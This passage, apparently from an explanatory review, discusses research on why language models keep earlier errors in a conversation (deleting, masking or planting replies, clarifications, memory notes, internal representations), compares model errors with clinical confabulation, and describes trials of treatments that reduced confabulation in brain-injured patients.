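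The researchers presented the same question and clues in three ways:

- all in one paragraph;
- all in one message, with the clues as a bulleted list;
- one clue per message, with the model replying each time. Only the last reply counted.

In every version, the model had 24 still frames from the video in its context from the start. Compared with their accuracy when given the paragraph, the 18 models were 97% as accurate with the list and only 75% as accurate with one clue at a time. Every model did worse with one clue at a time than with the list, though OpenAI's o3 lost much less accuracy than most.

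The models tended to guess too early. In conversations with seven clues, 87% of first replies named a specific answer, although the first clue usually left several possibilities open.

### Deleting and masking earlier replies

To find out how much these guesses contributed to the loss, Suresh and colleagues edited the recorded conversations of six models on 3,218 of the questions. In one version they deleted all the model's earlier replies but kept the user's messages, then had the model write its final answer again. In another they replaced the replies with a wrong guess. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right.

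| Model | All clues in one paragraph | One clue at a time | Earlier replies deleted | Wrong guess planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 46.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 57.0 | 40.4 | 52.5 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.1 | 35.1 | 45.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.9 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 15.7 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 31.9 | 20.8 | 27.1 | 8.9 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 31.4 | 22.4 | 24.8 | 5.9 |

Deleting the earlier replies raised every model's score, by 2.4 to 12.1 points, but no model matched its score for the single paragraph. So spreading the clues over several messages lowers scores somewhat even without the model's guesses. Repeating the whole question and all the clues in the last message, while keeping the earlier replies, raised scores by 1.6 to 11.7 points.

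Deleting text also moves everything after it to an earlier position, which might itself affect a model's answer. To rule this out, the researchers masked the earlier replies, hiding them from the model but leaving the position numbers of all the other text unchanged. In the five open models, masking gained 2.2 to 12.6 points, about as much as deletion. Masking requires control over how the model runs, but any programmer who sends a model the conversation can delete its earlier replies first.

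Inserting a wrong guess into the context lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and by 28.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B. This is close to the test suggested earlier for models that defended false film scenes, because the models had not made these guesses themselves. Evidently, a false answer in the context can make a model more likely to give that answer even if the model did not come up with it.

A smaller test with 150 questions and three models suggests that a model's earlier replies do harm mainly by stating a wrong answer. Replies with vague analysis but no answer did not clearly lower scores compared with the single word "Noted." Replies that named a wrong answer lowered the two open models' scores by 23 and 25 points. GPT-4.1's score fell by about six points, which could be chance.

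Replacing every earlier reply with "Noted." improved four of the six models in the main test. It worked poorly for Kimi-VL-A3B, which copied "Noted." as its final answer to about two thirds of the questions.

### Guesses that survive contradiction

Suresh and colleagues also looked at cases where a new clue ruled out the answer a model had just given. The 14 open models repeated the refuted answer in 29–65% of these cases. The four leading commercial models did so less often, from 14.7% for GPT-5.4 to 29.4% for GPT-4.1.

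The more often a model had repeated a wrong guess, the less likely it was to change it. Models dropped a wrong guess 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after giving it in four or more replies in a row. Hard questions also produce longer runs of wrong guesses, so this does not prove that repetition makes an error harder to drop. The experiments with deleted and planted replies are better evidence that earlier replies matter.

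Earlier replies also made the answers depend less on the video, even though the evidence was in the context all along. The researchers greyed out the frames that contained the evidence and compared the drop in score with the drop from greying out the same number of other frames. When seven models got all the clues in one paragraph, greying out the evidence lowered their scores by an average of 15.0 points more than greying out other frames. When they got one clue at a time, the difference was only 5.7 points, and deleting their earlier replies brought it back up to 13.7.

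Telling a model that its guess was wrong gave mixed results. Just before the last clue, the user named the model's earlier answer, called it incorrect and asked for a revision based on all the clues. This raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy from 28.7% to 40.0%, but Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4.1 each gained only 2.7 points, which could be chance. For these three models, deleting the replies worked about as well as the correction and didn't require knowing which guesses were wrong. LLaVA-Video-7B improved by only one point after the correction, but by 22 when the researchers masked its replies.

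A general instruction to "ignore your earlier answers" did not help. In 300 seven-clue conversations with Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.7%, a difference of ten right answers. Suresh and colleagues did not test why, but the instruction leaves every earlier guess in the context, where it can still influence the next one. It also doesn't identify the wrong guesses. Rana found a similar effect in experiments with forbidden words, where mentioning a word in order to ban it sometimes made it more likely to appear.

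### Acknowledging a clarification and acting on it

In the invented conversation about the library, the chatbot confirms that the opening year was 1923 but puts 1911 in the leaflet. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured a similar gap between what a model acknowledges and what it then writes. In this study, the user corrects a misunderstanding of their request rather than a factual error. For example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the model assumes this is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is about why a product launch failed. The model adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone of a board presentation.

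The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding, along with some handwritten ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results, including its own. The table shows how often the models acknowledged the clarification in words and how often they changed their work to fit it.

| Task | Acknowledged (%) | Revised (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
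| Coding | 93.5 | 86.4 | +7.1 |
| Planning | 96.4 | 93.3 | +3.1 |
| Writing | 84.0 | 94.3 | −10.3 |

In coding, the models acknowledged the clarification more often than they acted on it. In writing, the reverse was true because they often revised the text without comment. Across all tasks the difference was small, and Gemini 2.5 Flash acted on clarifications more often than it acknowledged them. These models therefore don't generally acknowledge a clarification without acting on it. Lin and colleagues think this happens more in coding because an early assumption affects many parts of a program, so a local change can't remove it.

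The order of the information also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 55.4% and 45.7%, respectively. An early misunderstanding may not be the only cause, since models can be sensitive to order for other reasons.

In a small experiment, the researchers told the model after the clarification to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. This raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5% and reduced the average score for traces of the old interpretation from 0.100 to zero. The experiments with such remedies had only 200 trials in total, so the ten-point gain may come from a few tasks.

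Cancelling the old interpretation helped the Gemini models, but telling the video model to "ignore your earlier answers" did not help. One difference is that the Gemini models had just received clarification of what the user meant, which could replace the discarded assumption. The video model had only the same clues as before. Each result comes from a single small test, and the results might not differ in larger tests.

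Preventing the wrong assumption worked better than correcting it. When the models could answer immediately, they settled on a wrong interpretation in 40% of cases. When they had to ask first, they never settled on a wrong interpretation, though traces of one sometimes remained. Those traces also disappeared when the models resolved the ambiguity first and then wrote the answer from scratch. This approach resembles errorless learning, which prevents people with amnesia from making wrong guesses while they learn.

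### Repairing the first error

If a false claim leads to further false claims, correcting the first one should prevent some of the others. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this on 111 answers in which one of three models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

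But replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well. Of the 97 answers where both versions could be compared, 45% had later errors when the replacement was correct and 39% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement therefore did not depend on the replacement being correct.

Some of the drop in errors may come from how the researchers chose the answers. They picked answers in which the first error was followed by others, so almost any new continuation would probably contain fewer. Changing the first fact may also have broken a chain of claims that depended on it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

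Sadi and colleagues also asked each question on its own, without the earlier answer. The models answered only two of the 111 correctly. Their first errors therefore came mostly from missing knowledge rather than slips, and deleting the conversation could not have supplied that knowledge.

### Keeping the original information

Deleting a conversation can also remove what a model needs to correct itself. Kwon (2026) studied this with memory notes in *Reclaim Evaluation*. In one example, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, but the model also reads a false remark that the pens cost $27 altogether. It concludes that the total is $55 instead of $46.

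Kwon then started a new chat with only a short note from the first one and told the model that the subtotal for the pens was wrong. When the note contained the wrong total but not the prices, neither of the two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3, found the right total. When a note of similar length kept the prices and dropped the wrong total, they found the right one 99–100% of the time. Adding irrelevant text to the note without prices made no difference.

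A note with a wrong total was also worse than an empty one. Llama and Grok always declined to answer when the note was empty, but when it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong number in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined with either note when they could answer freely. But when the software required a number, GPT-5.4 repeated the wrong total in 72% of cases and a Claude Sonnet model in all of them.

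In a single chat, with the prices still in the context, Llama corrected its total after a vague objection in 42% of cases when it had used the wrong figure for one turn, but in only 4% after eight turns. The decline was uneven, with a rate of 58% after four turns, and each rate was based on 24 attempts. An objection that named the pens still worked half the time after eight turns. Vague objections worked more often when unrelated text separated them from the error, so the model had not simply lost track of the prices.

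A model can't calculate the library's opening date the way it can calculate the bill from the prices, so a note would need to include the text of the plaque or a document that gives the date. If the note contains only "opened in 1911", the model has nothing to check the date against in a later chat.

### How a conversation changes a model's internal activity

The experiments described so far changed the context and observed the answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) also examined the internal activity of a model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether an answer to a yes/no question was true or false. They then gave the model ready-made conversations as if it had taken part in them.

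In one of these conversations, the model's replies describe the spiritual power of chakras and end with a claim to be a god. Afterwards, the classifier still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but on questions related to the conversation it tended to rate false answers as true and true ones as false. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

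The shift occurred even though the model had not written these conversations, just as Ni's results did not depend on whose reasoning it was. Clearly fictional stories had a much weaker effect. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the classifier's readings switched each time the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the activity reflects the role the model is playing at that point in the conversation rather than a lasting belief.

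This suggests another explanation for Tran's finding that a classifier of this kind sometimes rated a wrong answer as more likely to be right after the model had repeated it. The classifier may have measured how well the answer fitted the conversation. But Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, most of them role-plays, and none involved a user correcting a fact. They also measured the activity after an answer was in the text, so they can't tell whether the changed activity caused the changed answers.

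### Errors in the weights and errors held by the context

Deleting earlier replies helped all six video models, but starting a fresh chat fixed none of Tran's 81 persistent trivia errors. These results are compatible because the errors had different sources.

Tran's model gave its wrong answers when the context contained only the question, so the errors came from the model's weights. Starting a fresh chat only recreated the conditions that had produced them. The same applies to most of the errors that Sadi and colleagues studied.

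Many of the video errors arose during the conversation, because the models guessed before they had all the clues and those guesses influenced the final answer. Without the guesses, the models could make better use of the clues and the video. The context holds an error in place when the model gives it only because of text earlier in the conversation.

A model's weights can cause an error that the context then reinforces. Ni's model made its first mistakes with only the question in the context, but a bare correction was much less effective once the context also included the model's reasoning. When Ni ran the questions again without a note or the earlier reasoning, 21% of the wrong answers became correct. The model's answers to these questions had been unstable from the start, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change some of them. Tran's errors were more stable.

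### A test with fresh chats

A user can get a good idea of where an error comes from by asking the question again without the conversation:

1. Turn off the chatbot's memory and open a new chat, so that no note from the old one carries the error over.
2. Ask the original question, with any document or clues that the answer depends on. Leave out the old answer and the objection to it.
3. Do this in five separate new chats and compare the answers.

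| Answers in the new chats | Likely source of the error | What is likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer almost every time | The weights favour it | Giving the right answer, or a document that contains it |
| Different wrong answers | The weights contain no firm answer, and the model is guessing | The same, or letting the model say it does not know |
| The right answer almost every time | The earlier conversation held the error in place | Continuing in a new chat, or deleting the earlier replies |

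One new chat is not enough to test for the error, because a model's answers are partly random. If a model gives the old wrong answer half the time, that answer has a 50% chance of not appearing in one new chat, but only about a 3% chance of not appearing in any of five (0.5⁵).

A user who already knows the right answer can run a second test. In the library example, this means opening a new chat, stating that the library opened in 1923 and asking for the leaflet. If the leaflet has the date as 1923 in the new chat but 1911 in the old one, the old conversation was holding the error in place, even if the weights first produced it. If the date is 1911 in both, the weights are probably overriding the user's correction, as seems to have happened when Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted users about the *Seinfeld* episode.

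No study has yet checked how reliably this procedure identifies the source of an error. The procedure also can't show that a new answer is true. If five new chats all give 1908 as the year the library opened, a user who doesn't know the year has learned that the old conversation influenced the answer 1911, but still needs to check 1908 against the plaque.

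## Clinical tests of confabulation given to language models

Repeating a question in several new chats can help show whether an error comes from a model's weights or from the conversation, but not whether it resembles anything a clinician would see in a patient. Several research groups have tried to find out by turning clinical concepts into measurements for models.

### Kopelman's two types of confabulation

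The best known of these concepts is the distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of research on false memories, traces it to 1901, when the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer separated dream-like spontaneous confabulations from "confabulation of embarrassment", which covers a gap in memory. Berlyne later wrote of "fantastic" and "momentary" confabulations. Kopelman renamed the momentary kind provoked confabulation in 1987 because questions could set it off.

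*Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) tested language models for provoked confabulation. Its prompts referred to a section that did not exist, and the models answered as if it did. The paper suggests that the models may "honestly believe" the section exists. But a model could give the same answers by following the faulty instruction as well as it can, so they are not evidence of belief.

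*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tries to measure both types. It starts from Kopelman's study of patients with Korsakoff syndrome and Alzheimer's disease, in which spontaneous confabulations were confident, elaborate and coherent, and provoked ones were briefer wrong answers to direct questions. The paper turns this description into three measures:

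- Token entropy stands for confident delivery. It is the same quantity that Farquhar and colleagues use, but computed over the possible next tokens instead of over groups of answers. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a 99% chance and the other 1%.
- An elaboration ratio stands for the amount of story around an answer.
- The gap between the confidence a model reports and its actual confidence, presumably judged from its token probabilities, stands for failed self-monitoring.

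The experiment used 200 trivia answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model that can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning switched off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but it confabulated on 66%. By the experiment's measures, 29% of its answers were spontaneous confabulations and 37% were provoked.

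These labels agreed fairly well with hand labels on 50 examples (κ = 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If two labellers would agree on 30% of answers by chance, for instance, a κ of 0.71 means they agreed on about 80%.

Every one of these answers was a reply to a question, so none was spontaneous in the clinical sense of unprompted. Confidence and elaboration are poor evidence that a confabulation is spontaneous. In their 1996 study of 16 amnesic patients, Schnider and colleagues criticised earlier researchers for defining the spontaneous type with words such as "elaborate" and "severe", because spontaneous confabulations need not have these features.

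A measure of how elaborate the stories were could easily have put two of their patients in the wrong group. A 45-year-old man with a head injury told false stories that were neither grandiose nor elaborate, mostly about his usual pastimes. But he acted on them, and once asked to use a doctor's telephone to arrange that afternoon's deer hunt. A 53-year-old woman made up a story to explain why the hospital had to be in another city and described unrealistic plans for her day, but only when someone asked, and she never tried to carry out the plans.

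In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte point out that even in patients, some confabulations fit neither of Kopelman's types.

The 29% is therefore better read as the share of confident, elaborate false answers. Even so, the elaboration ratio may rise only because reasoning adds text, if it counts the reasoning. The change from refusing to answering is better supported. Accuracy rose by 14 points, while the share of questions that got neither a refusal nor a right answer rose from 28% to 83%.

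### Telling one's own words from someone else's

A person who remembers a date may have read it on a plaque or only guessed it. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two apart reality monitoring. It differs from Schnider's reality filtering, which separates memories that apply now from those that don't.

The standard explanation comes from the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye. In their account of source monitoring, people judge where a memory came from by its qualities. Memories of things seen or heard usually include more sensory detail and more of the setting, while memories of things a person thought up include more traces of the thinking that produced them. People make mistakes when these qualities are misleading, as when an imagined scene is unusually vivid. Researchers have linked such mistakes to confabulation, hallucinations and delusions.

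In the human test, a person sees some word pairs complete, such as "bed – pillow", and for others sees only the first word and imagines the second. Later the person says whether each second word was on the page or imagined. People do much better than chance but make many mistakes, often taking a word they imagined for one they saw.

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave a version of this test to six open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama families. The model received either a full word pair and had to copy the second word, or only the first word and had to fill in a blank for the second. It then had to label the second word "external" if the prompt had supplied it and "internal" if the model had come up with it itself.

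In the first experiment, the question about the source came in the same message or a few messages later. In the second, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about their sources, all in one conversation. In half of these runs it also received feedback on each answer, so the experiment also tests correction. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with 50 expected from guessing.

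| When the model had to name the source | Its own words | Supplied words |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 100 | near 50 to 100, depending on the model |
| After all the pairs, without feedback | 38.5 | 76.3 |
| After all the pairs, with feedback | 56.7 | 56.5 |

Most models leaned towards answering "internal", which makes the perfect score in the first row less impressive. When Gemma 3 12B, one of the smallest models, answered over several messages, it labelled all its own words correctly but only 48% of the supplied ones. Copying errors also affected the results. When the same model did everything in a single message, it replaced 63% of the supplied words with others, which makes the question about their source hard to interpret.

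After the delay the models leaned the other way. To separate such leanings from real discrimination, the researchers calculated

d′ = z(own words called own) − z(supplied words called own),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that gives the label "internal" to 84% of its own words and 16% of the supplied ones has a d′ of about 2. A model that can't tell them apart has a d′ of zero, however strongly it favours one label. Without feedback, most models were close to zero. One version of Gemma 3 27B called every one of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception, with a d′ of 2.0 on the shorter list and 1.6 on the longer one.

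Ranjan and colleagues see the higher score for supplied words as support for Johnson and Raye's view that the source of perceived items should be easier to identify after a delay. That seems too generous, because most models could not tell supplied words from words they had generated. A supplied word also has no sensory detail for a model. Both kinds of word appear in the model's own replies, because it has to copy the supplied ones, and the only certain clue is whether the earlier message contained a word or a blank.

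Forgetting can't explain the failures if that message was still in the model's context. But it may not always have been, because the researchers left the maximum context length at the software's default. If that was too short for some runs, the earliest pairs would have dropped out. Llama's good results suggest that at least part of the record was available to it.

Feedback barely changed combined accuracy on the models' own words and the supplied ones, which was about 57% with or without it. It mostly shifted errors from the models' own words to the supplied words. On the shorter list, Llama 3.3 70B's d′ improved to 2.3, but Gemma 3 12B's fell to about −1, so it systematically chose the wrong label. Feedback also made models more likely to miscopy a supplied word, multiplying the odds by 3.7 on the shorter list. The feedback indicated whether an answer was right but not why, much like a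 user's message that says only "that is wrong".

After the delay, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. Similarly, participants in the earlier human study were as certain of their wrong judgements about imagined words as of their right ones.

Ranjan and colleagues warn that a model might treat its own mistake as a fact the user supplied. In the library example, it would write "as you mentioned, the library opened in 1911". They did not test whether this makes an error harder to correct. Ni found that it hardly mattered whose reasoning was in the context, which gives some reason to doubt that it does.

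Giving a model the conversation history may reduce other kinds of false answer. In a small student study, *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar labelled 608 answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to prompts designed to make it confabulate. The model confabulated in 359 answers (59%), and did so more often without the conversation history. The history made the most difference for prompts that contained a false assumption or asked for information the model did not have.

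### Errors that another wording can fix

Many of these tests count false answers but don't measure whether the model could have given the right one. The October 2026 classification by Kim and colleagues does, because it separates errors that no rewording fixes from "semantic illusions", which some rewording does fix. The name comes from a trick question that psychologists use: how many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark? People often say "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

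The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia and other factual questions, using up to 30 rewordings of each question. The table shows how the wrong answers divided with ten rewordings. The last column gives the share of errors that published correction methods fixed, out of those they flagged. These methods rely on signs of uncertainty.

| Kind of error | No offer to abstain (%) | "I don't know" allowed (%) | Fixed, no offer to abstain (%) |
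|---|---|---|---|
| Right in at least one version | 62 | 64 | 29.5 |
| Wrong in every version, never uncertain | 36 | 4 | 3.9 |
| Never right, uncertain at least once | 2 | 32 | 0.0 |

When an instruction allowed the model to say "I don't know", most of the errors that no rewording had fixed moved to the last row. A single uncertain reply among all the versions of a question was enough to move it there, so this does not show that the model abstained reliably. The researchers chose the questions to cover every kind of error, so the shares may differ in ordinary use.

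The 62% is also easy to misread, because for a typical question in that group, Gemma was right in only 17% of the rewordings and Llama in 13%. Some of those correct answers could be luck. A model whose guesses are right 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Luck is probably not the main explanation, because the number of questions that changed category levelled off as the researchers added rewordings, whereas guessing should keep producing correct answers to new questions.

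Still, the difference in the last column suggests that the classification reflects a real difference between the errors. Methods that gave the model outside information did better on the errors that no rewording fixed, but repaired only about 20% of them. The rate was probably low because the added information often did not include the missing fact, which fits Tran's results with retrieved sentences.

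The clinical label is less convincing, because Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for errors they trace to absent or inaccessible knowledge, and some confabulating patients have stored the information. One of Schnider's patients, a 62-year-old woman who had had a stroke, produced 65 false words when recalling a word list over several attempts, compared with about one for healthy people. Many came from earlier tests or were related in meaning to the real words. But when she only had to recognise made-up words and meaningless designs she had seen before, she did as well as healthy people. Her performance depended on how the examiner tested her, which is closer to a semantic illusion.

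### The dispute over the comparison

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "confabulation" is a better metaphor than "hallucination" for a model's false statements. Like Kalai and colleagues, they object to "hallucination" because hallucination is a form of perception. They concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative.

The word is a sensible choice, but their suggestion that models confabulate because output depends partly on chance has not held up well. Ranjan and colleagues removed chance by always taking the most probable token, and the models still mislabelled their own words. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, many errors persisted at every setting, including one without chance.

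Smith and colleagues also compare a model to the left half of the brain working without the right, with a human supervisor supplying what is missing. None of the experiments in this section tests this comparison. Schnider's evidence from patients who act on false memories points to a small region under the frontal lobes, not to one half of the brain.

In *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) define a model's confabulation as an impulse to turn whatever information it has into a coherent story, and they consider this partly useful. Their definition may fit the invented essay about Nicholas's brother, but it does not fit every false answer, since more than half of the model's confabulations in the test based on Kopelman's types were of the brief kind.

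In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, the psychiatric researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) argue that language models resemble confabulating patients in behaviour, because both fill gaps with plausible, coherent material. But they say the mechanisms are fundamentally different, since a model has no memory of personal experiences and no executive control.

The word-pair experiments mostly support De Boer and colleagues. Models and people were both confident when they confused sources, but related words affected them differently. People think of a related word so easily that they later mistake it for one they saw. In models, relatedness slightly reduced copying errors and had almost no effect on judgements about the source. De Boer and colleagues also write that models lack robust source tracking, which was true of most of the models after a delay but not of Llama 3.3 70B.

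Two details of their comparison fit the evidence less well. They list repetition as uncharacteristic of confabulation in both patients and models. But Dalla Barba's patients confabulated again on nearly half of the same questions a year later, and all 81 wrong answers in Tran's main test were repeated when the questions were asked again. They also exclude errors that a model learned from false training data, because such a model is "simply misinformed". This exclusion is hard to apply in practice, because a misinformed model and one that always makes the same bad guess would both be wrong however the question was worded. The 4% of errors that were still given confidently when the model could say "I don't know" may include both kinds.

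In *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, Borrill (2026) makes the strongest claim, writing that the parallel between Korsakoff confabulation and a model's false statements "is not metaphorical—it is formal". Borrill argues that a model cannot revise a token once it is in the text, and that a confabulating brain likewise produces a memory without checking it against reality. In both cases, someone else has to find the error.

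Borrill offers a table of descriptions that the two systems share, but a formal equivalence would need a mapping precise enough that a result derived for one system could then be found in the other. The descriptions are so general that they also fit email and file synchronisation between computers, so they are unlikely to capture anything specific to Korsakoff syndrome.

The claim about models also explains too little. Models produce right answers one token at a time too, so this process cannot by itself determine which answers are false. The same model, using the same process, was wrong under one wording and right under another. A model can't erase a token, but it can contradict what it has just written in the next sentence, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it recalculated its answers under pressure.

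Borrill adds that false statements result from this structure, not from training. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder found patterns of internal activity linked to making up facts about unknown people and things. They could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening these patterns, even though it still wrote one token at a time.

The clinical half of the table also has problems. Borrill gives damage to the hippocampus as the root cause of Korsakoff confabulation, but Dalla Barba and La Corte place the classic damage in Korsakoff syndrome in the mammillary bodies and part of the thalamus, two other structures deep in the brain. They also think that a patient needs at least part of the hippocampus to confabulate at all.

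## Treatments that reduced confabulation in patients

Arguing with confabulating patients often fails, and it may lead them to confabulate more. Triviño and colleagues nevertheless reduced confabulation in a trial in Granada, Spain, by confronting patients with their errors. They gave ten patients nine sessions of learning, recall and feedback over three weeks. Ten others waited three weeks, and five of them then had the same treatment.

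All 20 patients had confabulated for at least three months without improvement, and all acted on their false memories. Those who could walk tried to leave for work. Some who were paralysed on one side tried to get up, and staff had to restrain them to prevent falls.

### One session of the treatment

A session had five steps:

1. The patient studied twelve items. Depending on the session, these were words and pictures, news and celebrities, or photographs and facts from the lives of the patient and the therapist. The patient saw or heard most of them but had to imagine some, such as an animal.
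2. The patient recalled as many items as possible. The therapist then gave cues for the missing ones.
3. For each remembered item, the patient said whether they had seen, heard or imagined it, and whether it came from the therapist or themselves.
4. The therapist went through the right answers, the gaps and every error, and showed the original material again.
5. Ten minutes after the learning phase, the patient recalled the items again, with the same questions and feedback.

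Patients did not have to answer. The therapist told them to pay more attention to the items and to think before they spoke, adding, "If you do not remember, not answering is better than guessing."

The therapist had presented the twelve items herself, so she knew the right answers and could prove them on the spot. Relatives who dispute a patient's account of last night's dinner can rarely prove what was eaten.

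### Results after three weeks

To measure the effect, Triviño and colleagues gave each patient three sessions without feedback before and after the three weeks. The items were the same both times but did not appear in the treatment, so patients could not improve just by memorising the treatment material. Patients could give at most 72 right answers, but the number of confabulations had no upper limit. The table shows the average per patient.

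| Type of answer | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting list, before | Waiting list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Right answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Errors about the source | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

The five patients who waited before treatment averaged 11.0 confabulations and 39.2 right answers after it, close to the first group's results.

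The third row matters because patients could have reduced their confabulations simply by saying less, as the therapist had advised. Instead, treated patients left slightly fewer questions unanswered than before, though this change was not statistically significant, and gave about 21 more right answers. In Tran's tests, by contrast, the model that could abstain also did so on many questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

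With only ten patients, the trial could have missed a moderate change in non-responses. The averages also don't show how responses to individual questions changed. Patients may have stopped answering some questions they used to get wrong and started answering others they used to leave blank.

Patients on the waiting list left fewer questions unanswered and confabulated more. Triviño and colleagues conclude that confabulation increases when patients are left to confabulate. But the second test repeated the items from the first, so they may have felt familiar enough for patients to attempt an answer even when they couldn't recall the right one.

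### Changes outside the test

The improvement extended to other tasks. On Dalla Barba's 60-question interview, which resembles his Confabulation Battery, the 15 treated patients went from 17.4 confabulations to 7.4. According to relatives and therapists, only two of them still acted on false memories after treatment, once a week or less. All ten patients on the waiting list still did so every day at the end of their three weeks.

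The patients' memory improved much less. After a long delay, they still recalled only about two words from a list of 16. But they produced half as many false words when recalling the list and mistook fewer new words for ones on the list. Before treatment, 11 of the 15 added things such as houses or rockets when redrawing an abstract figure from memory, compared with four afterwards.

Triviño and colleagues think the patients could still check their memories but weren't doing so. In their account, people start checking when two memories compete. In confabulating patients, one memory becomes dominant too early, so they notice no conflict and feel no doubt. The treatment taught them to check even when they felt no doubt. The researchers cite as evidence that three weeks is too short to repair damaged brain functions, and that patients were less certain of the few confabulations they still produced.

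Closer attention during learning could be a simpler explanation for part of the result. The therapist also told patients to look at the items more carefully, which would produce more right answers even if their checking stayed the same. Patients received this advice, the questions about sources and the feedback together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

### Weaknesses of the trial

The allocation was not random. The head of the hospital's neuropsychology department first assigned patients to the two groups in sequence. When several patients on the waiting list left hospital before their treatment, the researchers changed the rule so that patients from the city of Granada waited and those from other towns and villages had the treatment at once.

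The therapist wrote down the answers and knew which group each patient was in. This could have influenced the results, because deciding whether an answer is a confabulation takes judgement. The therapist is called Monica in the example sentences about her life, and this is the lead author's first name, so Triviño probably treated the patients herself.

The researchers analysed the data when each group had six patients, then continued to ten per group. They registered the trial only after they had the results, so there is no public record of which measures they had planned to use. The waiting list is also a weak comparison, because it does not show how much patients would have gained from nine sessions of some other activity with a therapist.

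Follow-up covered only five patients. Three averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, one had none after nine months, and one had six after 18 months. The paper's statement that the effect lasted beyond 18 months therefore depends on one person.

These weaknesses make the size of the effect uncertain, but the effect is harder to dismiss altogether. Confabulations fell by almost three quarters in the treated group while rising in the group waiting for treatment, then fell in the waiting group once it was treated too. None of the patients had Korsakoff syndrome, so the trial provides no evidence about that condition.

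### Earlier treatments of single patients

Triviño and colleagues based their treatment on two earlier cases. Brooks (2022) describes both in *Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services*, a thesis that reviews 13 treatment studies.

Dayus and van den Broek (2000) treated a 42-year-old man whose delusional confabulations had been stable for six years after a ruptured aneurysm. They trained him to notice his swearing. During interviews on familiar topics, he pressed a hand-held clicker whenever he heard himself swear, and the therapist kept a separate count. He earned praise when his count was within 25% of the therapist's, and later within 10%. His swearing fell by more than three quarters, and his delusional outbursts fell from 5.65 a day to 0.15, or about one a week.

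Although the training targeted swearing, the confabulations decreased too. This supports the researchers' prediction that the patient had a general problem with monitoring their own speech. The evidence comes from only one patient, but a spontaneous recovery after six years without change would be a coincidence.

The second patient, a 53-year-old woman treated by Del Grosso Destreri and colleagues (2002), had brain damage from herpes encephalitis. She kept a diary, and therapists compared the confabulations in it with what had happened. Her confabulations decreased and she became more aware of her problems. However, she might have been recovering anyway, because treatment began only four months after her illness. The treatment also included memory exercises, route planning, counselling and training for her family.

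In both cases, feedback was systematic and left the patient in no doubt about the error. Triviño and colleagues think this was critical, and they warn that unsystematic feedback seems to reinforce and help maintain confabulations. If relatives object only sometimes, and without proof, the patient can answer with a secondary confabulation, as Henry did. Patients may also trust a therapist more than their family. The warning is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because no group received unsystematic feedback.

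DeLuca (1992) describes an earlier programme with three levels of awareness: knowing that one has an impairment, recognising a confabulation as it happens, and anticipating one before it happens. Brooks reports that one patient's confabulations disappeared, while another's became rarer and more plausible. The first patient started treatment only a month after his aneurysm, so he too might have recovered without it.

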